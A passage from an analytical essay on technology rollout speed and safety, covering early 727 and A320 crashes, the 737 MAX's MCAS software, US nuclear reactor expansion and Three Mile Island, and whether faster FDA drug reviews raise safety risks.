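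As with the Comet, the similarity of the accidents is better evidence than their number. All four aircraft were coming in to land. The 727 had new wing flaps that let it use short runways, but they produced so much drag that it could sink very fast. FAA's *Boeing Model 727-22* describes the accident at Salt Lake City, where the aircraft was descending at about 2,300 feet per minute instead of the normal 800. The first officer reached for the throttles, but the captain stopped him, saying "not yet". When the captain called for power, it was too late, because jet engines of that time took several seconds to respond. The captain had 334 hours on the 727, and the first officer had 84.

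Investigators blamed the pilots at Cincinnati and Salt Lake City, and never settled the cause of the other two crashes. In the Cincinnati case they found "no design deficiencies or unsatisfactory operating characteristics" in the 727, according to Time's *The 727 Cleared*. That seems right about the aircraft, since airlines changed their training and crashes of this kind stopped. But the new design had made some of the pilots' earlier experience misleading, because a descent that a pilot could correct in an older airliner could be fatal in a 727.

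The Salt Lake City crash also exposed a failure to learn from earlier accidents. Everybody on board survived the impact, but 43 people died because of a fire from a broken fuel line. A DC-8 accident in 1961 and a Boeing 707 accident in 1964 had already shown that the rules on evacuation and survival were inadequate, but the FAA was still considering changes. After Salt Lake City, it acted faster. The new rules required fuel lines that could bend without leaking, and applied to aircraft already in service as well as new ones.

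The A320 was a larger step because it was the first generation 4 airliner. It had three fatal crashes in its first four years. In June 1988 an Air France crew flew one low over an airshow at Habsheim, in eastern France, and hit the trees beyond the runway. Three of the 130 passengers died, according to Code7700's *Case Study Air France 296*. An Indian Airlines A320 crashed at Bangalore in February 1990, killing 92 people, and an Air Inter A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87.

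These numbers are too small to settle much. Suppose A320s had made a million flights by January 1992. At 0.7 fatal accidents per million flights, the lowest rate that generation 2 sustained, a type would have about a 1 in 30 chance of three or more fatal accidents. Excluding Habsheim, which happened during a display and not an ordinary flight, leaves two, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 6. The evidence for a rise would be stronger if the A320 had made fewer flights. But people study the early years of the 727 and the A320 because those aircraft crashed, which weakens the evidence.

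### How automation changed pilots' errors

The Strasbourg accident probably involved an error that pilots could not have made in older cockpits. The crew were using the autopilot to descend towards the runway, and probably wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. One knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on which mode was active, and the same small window displayed either setting. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit the mountain about 45 seconds later. Investigators couldn't prove that the crew had confused the modes but thought it highly likely. Airbus later changed the display to show that rate as "-3300".

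The captain had 162 hours on the A320, according to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The crew also barely spoke to each other and missed several standard checks. An alarm might still have saved them, but Air Inter hadn't fitted ground proximity warnings to its A320s, then the newest airliners in the world. French trials in the 1970s had produced many false alarms, and France didn't make the equipment compulsory. American airlines had used it for 17 years, and by 1992 about 95 per cent of the world fleet covered by international standards had it.

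Researchers had expected trouble of this kind. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to watch a machine that almost never fails, which people do badly, and take over in unusual situations with skills that have faded from lack of use. Earl Wiener, who studied airline pilots for NASA in the 1980s, described "clumsy automation", which reduces work during quiet parts of a flight, such as cruise, and adds to it when the crew is busiest. For example, a pilot may have to reprogram a computer just before landing because a controller has changed the runway. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied *mode errors*, in which a pilot does something that would be correct in one mode while the system is in another. Pilots find it harder to keep track of the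 mode when a system has more modes and changes them by itself more often.

In April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The first officer had accidentally set the automatic system to abandon the landing and climb. He kept pushing the nose down to land, while the autopilot adjusted the tail to bring the nose up, until the aircraft climbed steeply and stalled. Airbus had already offered airlines a modification that would have let a pilot overpower the autopilot in this situation, but China Airlines hadn't yet installed it.

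The FAA then set up a team to study how crews and automation work together. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), the team's report, found that automated aircraft generally had a better safety record than the previous generation. But pilots of every aircraft type told the team about automation that did things they hadn't expected. Common questions in the cockpit were "What is it doing now?" and "What will it do next?" The team thought certification rules hadn't kept up. For example, the rules required manufacturers to consider how much work a design gave the pilots, but not whether it would lead them into mistakes.

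The team also objected to an argument it heard many times, that a feature must be safe if it had never caused an accident. It wanted regulators to track errors, incidents and training difficulties as well as accidents. It also noticed that airlines often declined to buy safety improvements unless a regulator required them or an accident created pressure, because the benefit was harder to calculate than the cost.

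The evidence from automation is consistent with the accident rates, because new cockpits removed more errors than they introduced. But the errors they introduced were new to pilots, and the industry took a long time to learn about them. In 2006 the FAA and the airline industry began a study to update the 1996 report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2006). The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013) delivered its 29 findings and 18 recommendations seven years later.

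Military records give some support to Downer's view that experience carries over between similar designs. RAND's *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime* found that a large carry-over of technical experience from the same company's previous model might improve a fighter's safety at least as much as a second engine. But that experience was among engineers, while the weak point in the 727 and the early A320 was what pilots had learned on other aircraft.

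### Confidential reports and independent investigators

Problems of this kind occur on ordinary flights before they cause a crash, but often only the crew knows about them. In December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 hit a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. They reported it, and United warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

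In 1976 the United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and controllers report their own mistakes in confidence. NASA runs it so that they don't have to report to the agency that can suspend their licences. Between January 1983 and April 1991 it received 64 reports from crews whose ground proximity alarm had sounded, and in at least 35 of them the crew said the alarm had prevented an accident. Accident statistics couldn't have shown this, because none of these aircraft crashed. But such reports can't show how often these incidents happen, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report them.

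Incident reports may be collected but not reach the people who need them. The Strasbourg investigators learned of several A320 incidents only after the crash. French law required airlines to report incidents to the accident bureau, yet many technical documents reached neither the bureau nor the regulator. In the United States, a plan for the major airlines to exchange safety data in January 1996 fell through, mainly because of worries about lawsuits.

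Investigators need independence for a similar reason. Under international rules, an accident investigation exists to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. France runs a separate judicial inquiry into who was responsible, and at Strasbourg both inquiries needed the same wreckage and recorders. The judge required strict procedures that sometimes threatened to hinder the safety investigators. Investigators also need independence from the regulator, which approved the aircraft and may have made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can criticise the FAA but can't order it to act.

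Even good investigations can come too late. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, worries that delays are holding back safety improvements, according to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX on the old airframe partly because airlines wanted a more economical 737 that their pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. The new engines had to be mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose tend to rise more in some steep manoeuvres. To make the MAX handle like its predecessor, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

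Boeing originally designed MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to make small adjustments in rare conditions. During flight tests, Boeing made the adjustments about four times as large and allowed them at lower speeds. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

MCAS also removed a protection that 737 pilots were used to. In earlier versions, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down, but on the MAX it didn't stop MCAS. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it assumed that a crew would recognise any failure as a known problem with the tail adjustment and turn off its motor with two switches. Boeing's safety analysis allowed the crew about four seconds to react. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than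 ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. After Strasbourg, Nagoya and the 1996 report, Boeing and the FAA had good reason to test that assumption on ordinary airline crews with several alarms sounding at once.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew eventually used the two switches and landed safely. Their written report didn't mention the switches or the stall warning that had shaken the control column throughout the flight, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. The next morning it took off from Jakarta with a different crew and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

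Boeing and the FAA identified MCAS as a likely cause within days. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to recognise the problem and use the switches, and Boeing soon explained MCAS to the airlines and began to redesign it. In December FAA staff estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That number is intolerable, but it covered several decades and a future fleet of thousands. For the few hundred aircraft then flying, the estimate implied only a small chance of a crash in the months before the new software was ready, and the FAA let them keep flying.

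On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. Ethiopian officials said that the pilots had performed all of Boeing's procedures, CNN reported. The crew did switch off the motor that adjusts the tail, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the wheel that adjusts it by hand. They seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators later complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines near take-off power. China grounded the MAX the day after the crash and the United States two days later, and soon all 371 MAX aircraft were out of service.

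The MAX had two fatal crashes in a little over half a million flights. That is between three and four per million, against 0.14 per million for generation 3 as a whole. A type with the generation's usual rate would have at least two fatal crashes in that many flights only about one time in 300. This is strong evidence that the MAX was riskier than its generation, even without considering that both crashes had the same cause.

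The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and it can't push the nose down harder than a pilot can pull it up. Pilots have to use a simulator to train for a failure. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS and orders a review of regulators' assumptions about how pilots respond.

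The learning lag was about three and a half years, not much shorter than the Comet's, but the time was divided very differently. Investigators took about eight months after the Elba accident in 1954 to find the cause. In 2018 they found a likely cause within days, but the fix took two years to finish. The faster investigation didn't prevent the second crash, of the Ethiopian flight, during those two years, because the authorities treated a warning to pilots as an adequate substitute for the repair.

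Downer's explanation of aviation's success still holds after this case, but it needs an addition. Regulators can judge the size of a step by how much of the aircraft has changed, and the MAX was a small step by that measure. They also have to ask how much the change alters what pilots need to know. The A320 was a much larger engineering step, and its generation now has the lowest accident rate of the four.

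None of the accidents that Airbus lists for 2025 involved a MAX. The type's most serious failure since its return to service came in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month while the company improved its factories, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

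## What happened when reactors grew faster than operating experience

In the 1960s, American electricity companies ordered reactors up to four times as large as any in operation, and they had placed about 60 orders before the first large unit entered service in 1968. They had nothing like the operating record available to airlines, which can usually observe a million flights by one type of aircraft before ordering its successor.

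Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, list how many reactors American utilities ordered and put into service each year. The reactor-years in this table are a rough calculation from their counts, plus Shippingport, a government-owned power station that they leave out. Sizes are approximate and in megawatts (MW) of electricity:

| End of | Largest unit operating | Largest unit ordered so far | Reactor-years so far |
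|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 (Shippingport) | 265 (Indian Point 1) | 0 |
| 1963 | 265 (Indian Point 1) | 515 (Oyster Creek) | 15 |
| 1966 | 265 (Indian Point 1) | 1,065 (Browns Ferry) | 40 |
| 1970 | 809 (Dresden 2) | 1,150 | 90 |
| 1974 | 1,065 (Browns Ferry 1) | 1,300 | 210 |

The table omits a government reactor at Hanford that made plutonium for weapons and, from 1966, electricity as well.

Most of the early reactor-years came from small prototypes. By the end of 1970, units of more than 400 MW had run for a total of only about ten reactor-years, and utilities had ordered about 100 of them.

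Each new reactor also took years to start providing operating experience. A company that applied for a construction permit in mid-1966 typically didn't have its reactor in commercial service until September 1973. Meanwhile, the industry's installed capacity doubled about every two years. If total operating experience grew as fast, and lessons took four years to emerge, as they did with the Comet, three-quarters of that experience was too recent to have produced any.

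### Why utilities ordered so many

In 1962 reactors still cost too much to compete with coal, and engineers expected larger ones to be cheaper per kilowatt. A common rule of thumb for industrial plants is that cost rises with output to the power of 0.6, so doubling a plant's output raises its total cost by about 52 per cent and cuts the cost per kilowatt by about 24 per cent. But utilities didn't want to risk their money on the first large reactors.

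The manufacturers took the risk instead. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt, when coal plants cost $110 to $160 and burned more expensive fuel. This was a *turnkey contract*, under which the manufacturer designs and builds the whole plant, gets it licensed and hands it over ready to run. Westinghouse had to offer similar prices to compete. Utilities had bought 13 units this way by mid-1966, and the two companies lost roughly $1 billion on them.

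According to one account that Montgomery and Quirk discuss, General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but to break even if it built three such plants, because practice would lower the cost. The losses grew, and in June 1966 the company stopped offering turnkey contracts in the United States. Utilities kept ordering reactors because they had seen the turnkey prices and assumed they could build for about the same amount themselves.

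Montgomery and Quirk doubt that low prices alone explain why utilities wanted reactors. A nuclear plant protected a utility against rising coal prices. Regulators also based a utility's permitted profit on how much capital it had invested, which favoured plants that were expensive to build and cheap to run. These were sensible reasons to want a reactor, but neither encouraged anyone to wait and see how the first large ones performed.

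### More heat than the containment could hold

Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments that keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and the fuel melts unless water carries that heat away. This *decay heat* is about 6 per cent of a reactor's full heat output just after shutdown and a little over 1 per cent an hour later. A Browns Ferry unit produced about 3,300 MW of heat at full power, so its decay heat was roughly 200 MW at first and 40 MW after an hour.

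For small reactors, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, relied on a strong containment building to hold whatever escaped from a damaged core. Containment might not be enough for large reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* describes how analysts imagined tons of molten fuel burning through the reactor vessel and the concrete floor, or steam pressure bursting the building. *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety, reports that an AEC task force concluded in 1967 that a core melt could breach the containment.

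Regulators therefore had to make sure that the core never melted. They relied on the *emergency core cooling system*, a set of pumps and tanks that floods the core if a pipe breaks and the normal cooling water escapes. Nobody had tested such a system on a large reactor. In 1963 the AEC's contractor in Idaho had begun a $19.4 million programme to build a small reactor, called LOFT, and drain its coolant as a test. But the AEC changed the design and moved money to a new type of reactor it preferred. LOFT did not run its first such test with nuclear fuel until December 1978, when dozens of large commercial reactors were already operating.

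In the meantime, a much smaller experiment caused alarm. In early 1971 researchers in Idaho heated a nine-inch model core electrically, let its water escape and then pumped in emergency coolant. Steam pressure held the coolant back, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The result showed that engineers couldn't yet be sure real emergency cooling systems would work, though the model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to show that they would fail.

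The AEC wanted to settle the matter quickly and quietly. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how hot a plant could run its fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, attacked the rules, and some of the AEC's own laboratory scientists shared its doubts. Public hearings began in early 1972 and ran for 135 days over a year and a half. The final rules lowered the temperature limit for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. In 1973 the AEC also stopped reactors from growing by capping new ones at 3,800 MW of heat, or about 1,300 MW of electricity.

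*No Undue Risk*, a history by the present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says that the new rules led some manufacturers to redesign their fuel and one utility to close an old plant rather than modify it. The LOFT tests later showed that the calculations the rules required were pessimistic, so real reactors had more margin than the AEC had assumed. Prevention succeeded here because wide margins made up for missing knowledge. But the AEC had licensed the first large plants before it had either the test results or the stricter rules. Congress split the AEC in 1975 and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC.

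### Cost estimates that got worse

In *Light Water* (1978), Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian found that experience with these reactors had neither lowered costs nor made cost estimates more reliable. Buyers had relied on forecasts because so few plants were finished, and by the time the plants they had ordered were finished, the industry was ordering different ones.

Montgomery and Quirk's figures allow a simple check. They give the average estimated cost per kilowatt soon after utilities ordered a group of reactors, and again at intervals while the reactors were under construction:

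| Year of order | First estimate | Estimate about four years later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 (without turnkey contracts) | $122 | $188 | 54% |
| 1968 | $156 | $359 | 130% |
| 1971 | $301 | $591 | 96% |

The later estimates were less accurate than the earlier ones, though they should have been more accurate if the estimators had been learning. Faster general inflation in the 1970s accounts for part of the difference.

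Rising costs don't show that reactors were becoming more dangerous, because some of the money paid for safety. Montgomery and Quirk blamed the increases before 1970 mainly on bottlenecks in factories, construction and licensing, and those after 1970 mainly on stricter safety standards, environmental reviews and other changes that opponents of nuclear power had brought about. Regulators could also order changes to plants already in operation, which the industry calls *backfitting*. By 1976 they had ordered 64 such changes at one small plant, Humboldt Bay in California. An industry that keeps finding and correcting faults may have rising costs while its accident rate falls, so evidence about safety has to come from accidents and precursors.

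### Three Mile Island and the warning from Davis-Besse

The emergency cooling hearings had focused on a large pipe breaking suddenly, but the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak, much like the earlier one at Davis-Besse.

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor and then failed to close, so cooling water escaped. As the pressure fell, steam formed in the system and pushed water up into the pressuriser, the tank whose level the operators watched. The gauge made it look as if the reactor had too much water, so they turned off the emergency cooling pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open, and they blocked the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so it produced little decay heat, and the fuel survived.

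Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw what could have happened had it been running at full power. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's safety analysis, wrote a memorandum proposing that the company tell all its customers when operators could safely turn off the pumps. Another department asked whether leaving the pumps on might cause other problems. Nobody answered for months, and the company sent out no advice. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, also pursued the event and managed to see two of the agency's five commissioners on 22 March 1979.

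The accident began six days later, at about 4 a.m. on 28 March, when pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second unit. This was another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and it had been in commercial service for three months. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left their valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, the relief valve opened, and the chain reaction shut down automatically within seconds. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

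The emergency cooling came on automatically about two minutes into the accident. The operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rising, as it had at Davis-Besse, and within a few minutes they cut the flow back. They had been trained not to fill the pressuriser completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. The valve had been open for two hours and 22 minutes when someone blocked the leak. By then, the top of the core was out of the water and overheating.

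Despite the meltdown, the containment held and very little radiation escaped. The emergency cooling, much disputed in 1972, worked until operators turned it down. Dunn had foreseen the most dangerous part of the accident and had known what to tell the operators, whatever Perrow thought about the combination of failures as a whole.

### The reforms after 1979

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, the commission criticised the operators' training, the confusing control room, the utility, the manufacturer and the NRC. It told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

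Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect every American nuclear station, and INPO reports the results to the utility's chief executive. It also circulates lessons from incidents and accredits training programmes. Utilities had a strong motive to cooperate. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, pointed out that every reactor is "hostage, in a sense, to the poorest performing units", because an accident at one could turn the public against all of them.

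The NRC stationed inspectors permanently at every plant and set up an office to analyse operating data. From 1984 a stricter rule required utilities to report certain kinds of events to the NRC in writing. Operators trained on simulators of their own control rooms, and new emergency instructions let them respond to what the instruments showed even if they didn't know what had failed.

According to figures the industry widely quotes, the average American reactor had 2.38 significant events in 1985 and 0.10 in 1997, a fall of 96 per cent. A fall that large probably reflects a real improvement, even if regulators had become somewhat more lenient about what they counted. Its cause is less clear. The series begins six years after the accident, when many of the reforms were already in place. The industry had also stopped ordering reactors, and staff were running the same plants year after year.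 Downer would expect safety to improve under those conditions.

The improvement wasn't uniform. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning the industry had missed in 1977, found that leaking coolant had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining still held in the pressure. The plant had let this visible problem grow for years.

### Pace, organisation and standard designs

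The Office of Technology Assessment attributed some of the industry's troubles to immature technology and to a commitment to large reactors "before any had been completed". The rush of orders also took up regulators' time, and 26 plants were waiting for construction permits by the end of 1967. According to the NRC's own history, the AEC and the early NRC concentrated on design and construction and had no comprehensive system for regulating how utilities ran their plants.

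Pace alone can't explain Three Mile Island. Investigators had understood the Davis-Besse event, and an engineer had written down the remedy. The only step that failed was passing the remedy on to other plants, and eighteen months was more than enough time to do that. Poor organisation explains this failure better than haste does. The Office of Technology Assessment also noted that some utilities had built similar reactors at acceptable cost and run them safely and reliably. Since these utilities bought from the same manufacturers in the same years as the less successful ones, management must explain much of the difference.

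Other critics blamed the variety of designs. Four American manufacturers sold competing reactors, and engineering firms adapted them to each site. The MIT LWR Study Group's *The Future Development and Acceptance of Light Water Reactors in the U.S.* (1978) estimated that measures such as standard designs might cut construction costs by 5 to 30 per cent, but described uncertain regulation and public mistrust as more serious problems. Standard designs would also have made it easier to apply one plant's lessons at another. But Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island already had similar reactors from the same manufacturer, and the lesson from Davis-Besse still didn't reach Three Mile Island.

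Having a variety of reactor designs can also help early on. Allen (1976), in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, found that because the AEC had developed many kinds of reactor, the failure of one project didn't disrupt the whole effort. She criticised the AEC for failing to separate experiments, which are supposed to uncover faults, from demonstrations, which are supposed to persuade buyers that a design is ready. The turnkey plants had to serve both purposes, and buyers were persuaded before the faults had time to appear.

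The three explanations are partly connected. Fast ordering left regulators and manufacturers less time to deal with reports from operating plants, and every variation in design gave them more to check. If the industry had grown more slowly, Dunn's memorandum might have received a quicker answer. But there would have been no need to rely on slower growth if somebody at Babcock & Wilcox or the NRC had been responsible for making sure operators heard about such events.

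### France built quickly with few designs

France expanded even faster for its size. After the oil crisis of 1973, the state utility EDF ordered Westinghouse-type water-cooled reactors from a single manufacturer, Framatome. It connected 54 of them to the grid between 1977 and 1993, in only two sizes, 900 and 1,300 MW. One company ran them all, so lessons from one plant didn't have to pass between competitors to reach another. Construction costs per kilowatt still rose, according to Arnulf Grubler's *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (2010), though later studies based on EDF's accounts found a smaller increase.

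None of these reactors has had a meltdown. That suggests fast construction need not lead to a serious accident if the builder repeats its designs, but the evidence is weak. American reactors of this general kind have had one meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years, and France has about half as many reactor-years. If French reactors were as likely to melt down as American ones, France would have had about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding a meltdown.

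Reactors built to a standard design also share its faults. In late 2021 EDF found cracks in emergency cooling pipes at its Civaux plant and then had to inspect similar pipes elsewhere. At one point in 2022, 32 of its 56 reactors were out of service, some for routine maintenance. EDF found the cracks before they caused an accident. They were worst in newer designs, in which French engineers had made a modest change to the layout of the pipes, and the older 900 MW reactors had few. The change had introduced a fault that took decades to discover, even in a standardised fleet.

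### The American drive for faster licensing

The United States is trying to build quickly again. An executive order of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100 in 2024. Capacity would have to double every 13 years to meet that goal, far slower than in the 1960s and 1970s, when it doubled every two years. The order gave the commission at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor, which had previously taken several years, and until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations.

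The NRC will miss that date for much of the work. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in September that the rewriting would continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The largest piece may be a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing, which the agency published in the summer (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

Some smaller changes are final. Public hearings on disputed applications should now take about a year, or six months in the simplest cases, and will start before the NRC's staff finish their technical review (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November the agency announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other important safety questions (Newsroom America,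 *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). That focus makes sense if the NRC can tell which designs are really new, but the 737 MAX shows that a regulator can easily misjudge this.

Critics also see a return to the AEC's double role. The order requires the NRC's mission to include facilitating nuclear power as well as ensuring safety, and the NRC must now submit rule changes to the White House for approval. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said the administration's orders had compromised the agency's independence. Nieh denied this and told Murphy that the NRC would spend more than 18 months on an application if safety required it.

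A second order of the same day, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), set up a separate route for test reactors, in which the Department of Energy approves them instead of the NRC. The order aimed for three to reach *criticality*, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. Four did so, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026). One of them, Aalo-X in Idaho, reached criticality only eight months after construction began, according to its developer, quoted in Department of Energy (2026).

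At least two of the four, Aalo-X and Mark-0, reached criticality at zero power, meaning that the chain reaction produced almost no heat. Mark-0's test therefore left almost no decay heat and couldn't show whether the reactor's cooling would work in an accident, so the department overstates the result when it says the test confirmed that the reactor could operate safely. Many of the new designs are small, which limits the harm they could do and makes them easier to replace, as Collingridge recommended. But the department first chose 11 projects from ten companies, so the industry may again have little experience with each design.

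Companies can now use results from such test reactors to support an application for a commercial licence. They have to identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The department expects the first electricity from reactors of this kind in 2027. If a company applied for a commercial licence on the day its test reactor started producing power, the NRC would have to decide with at most 18 months of operating experience, less than the Comet had before the crash off Elba.

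## Whether faster drug approval costs safety

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has promised companies a decision on new drugs within a fixed time. It has approved hundreds of drugs since then, so researchers can check whether the ones it hurried turned out to be more dangerous, whereas there are too few nuclear reactors for a similar test.

Unlike aircraft and reactors, a medicine also stays the same after approval. What doctors learn about it remains relevant for as long as they prescribe it, often for decades. But each new molecule may do harm in a way no earlier drug did, so much of the learning starts again with every approval.

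### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a sweet solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but didn't test whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. In 1938 Congress made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the drug could normally go on sale.

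In 1960 the Merrell company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that had been on sale in West Germany since 1957. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day review period. In November 1961 a German paediatrician linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. About 10,000 children were affected worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases occurred in the United States, where Merrell had handed out the drug for trials.

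Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve thalidomide. Her delay worked because people in other countries were already taking the drug, and news of the harm arrived before she had to decide. In 1962 Congress ended approval by default and required companies to prove that a drug works. The FDA once approved most drugs within a few months, according to Harvard News Office (2008), but its reviews slowed as it added checks after thalidomide and other mistakes.

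### Harms that trials miss

Companies typically test a drug on a few thousand people before approval. Suppose 3,000 patients take it and none suffers a particular side effect. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. So the trial can't rule out a risk as high as 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If a million people then take the drug, 1,000 could suffer a harm that nobody saw in the trial.

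Even much larger numbers of patients may be too few to confirm a rare side effect. On 9 November 2026 the FDA required a new warning on all GLP-1 drugs, the class used for diabetes and weight loss that includes Ozempic. The drugs may raise the risk of a rare condition that can permanently damage the sight of one eye, according to FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026). Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) reports that the agency pooled 126 trials with 134,253 patients and found 15 probable cases, ten among patients on the drugs and five among patients on a placebo. The rates were 6.4 cases per 100,000 patient-years on the drugs and 3.8 in the comparison groups, a difference that could easily be chance.

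The FDA also looked at the records of diabetes patients in ordinary care and found that the risk was 43 per cent higher with GLP-1 drugs than with one older class of diabetes drug, but not significantly higher than with another. The first GLP-1 drug went on sale in 2005, but the study that prompted the concern didn't appear until 2024, and it's still unclear whether the drugs increase the risk.

Doctors can sometimes spot a drug's harm because the injury is rare, as the limb defects from thalidomide were. An increase in a common illness is much harder to notice. Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in May 1999, raised the risk of a heart attack, but many of the people who took it were old enough to be at risk of one anyway.

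In 2000 a trial with about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4 per cent of those taking Vioxx and 0.1 per cent of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA had the result added to the label in 2002, but sales continued until a placebo-controlled trial settled the question. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on the placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

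At those rates, a doctor with 50 patients on Vioxx would have seen about one extra case every three years, with nothing to distinguish it from cases the drug hadn't caused. But David Graham, a drug-safety specialist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Faster approval can mean reviewing the evidence more quickly or requiring less of it, and the two may have quite different effects on safety. Critics of fast approval often cite Vioxx because it had a six-month priority review. Only about 5,000 patients had taken part in the main trials before approval, and few had taken the drug for long. Reviewers with another six months would have been studying the same data.

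### The dispute over review deadlines

The 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to finish 90% of reviews on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, those that seemed to improve on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest. The 12-month deadline became ten months after 1997. If the agency missed these targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

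In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They reasoned that reviewers about to miss a deadline would be tempted to stop asking questions. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 per cent later left the market for safety reasons or received a *boxed warning*, the FDA's strongest label warning, against 3 per cent of the others. The odds of a boxed warning were 4.4 times as high for these drugs as for the others, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.2 to 20.5, so the effect could have been small or very large.

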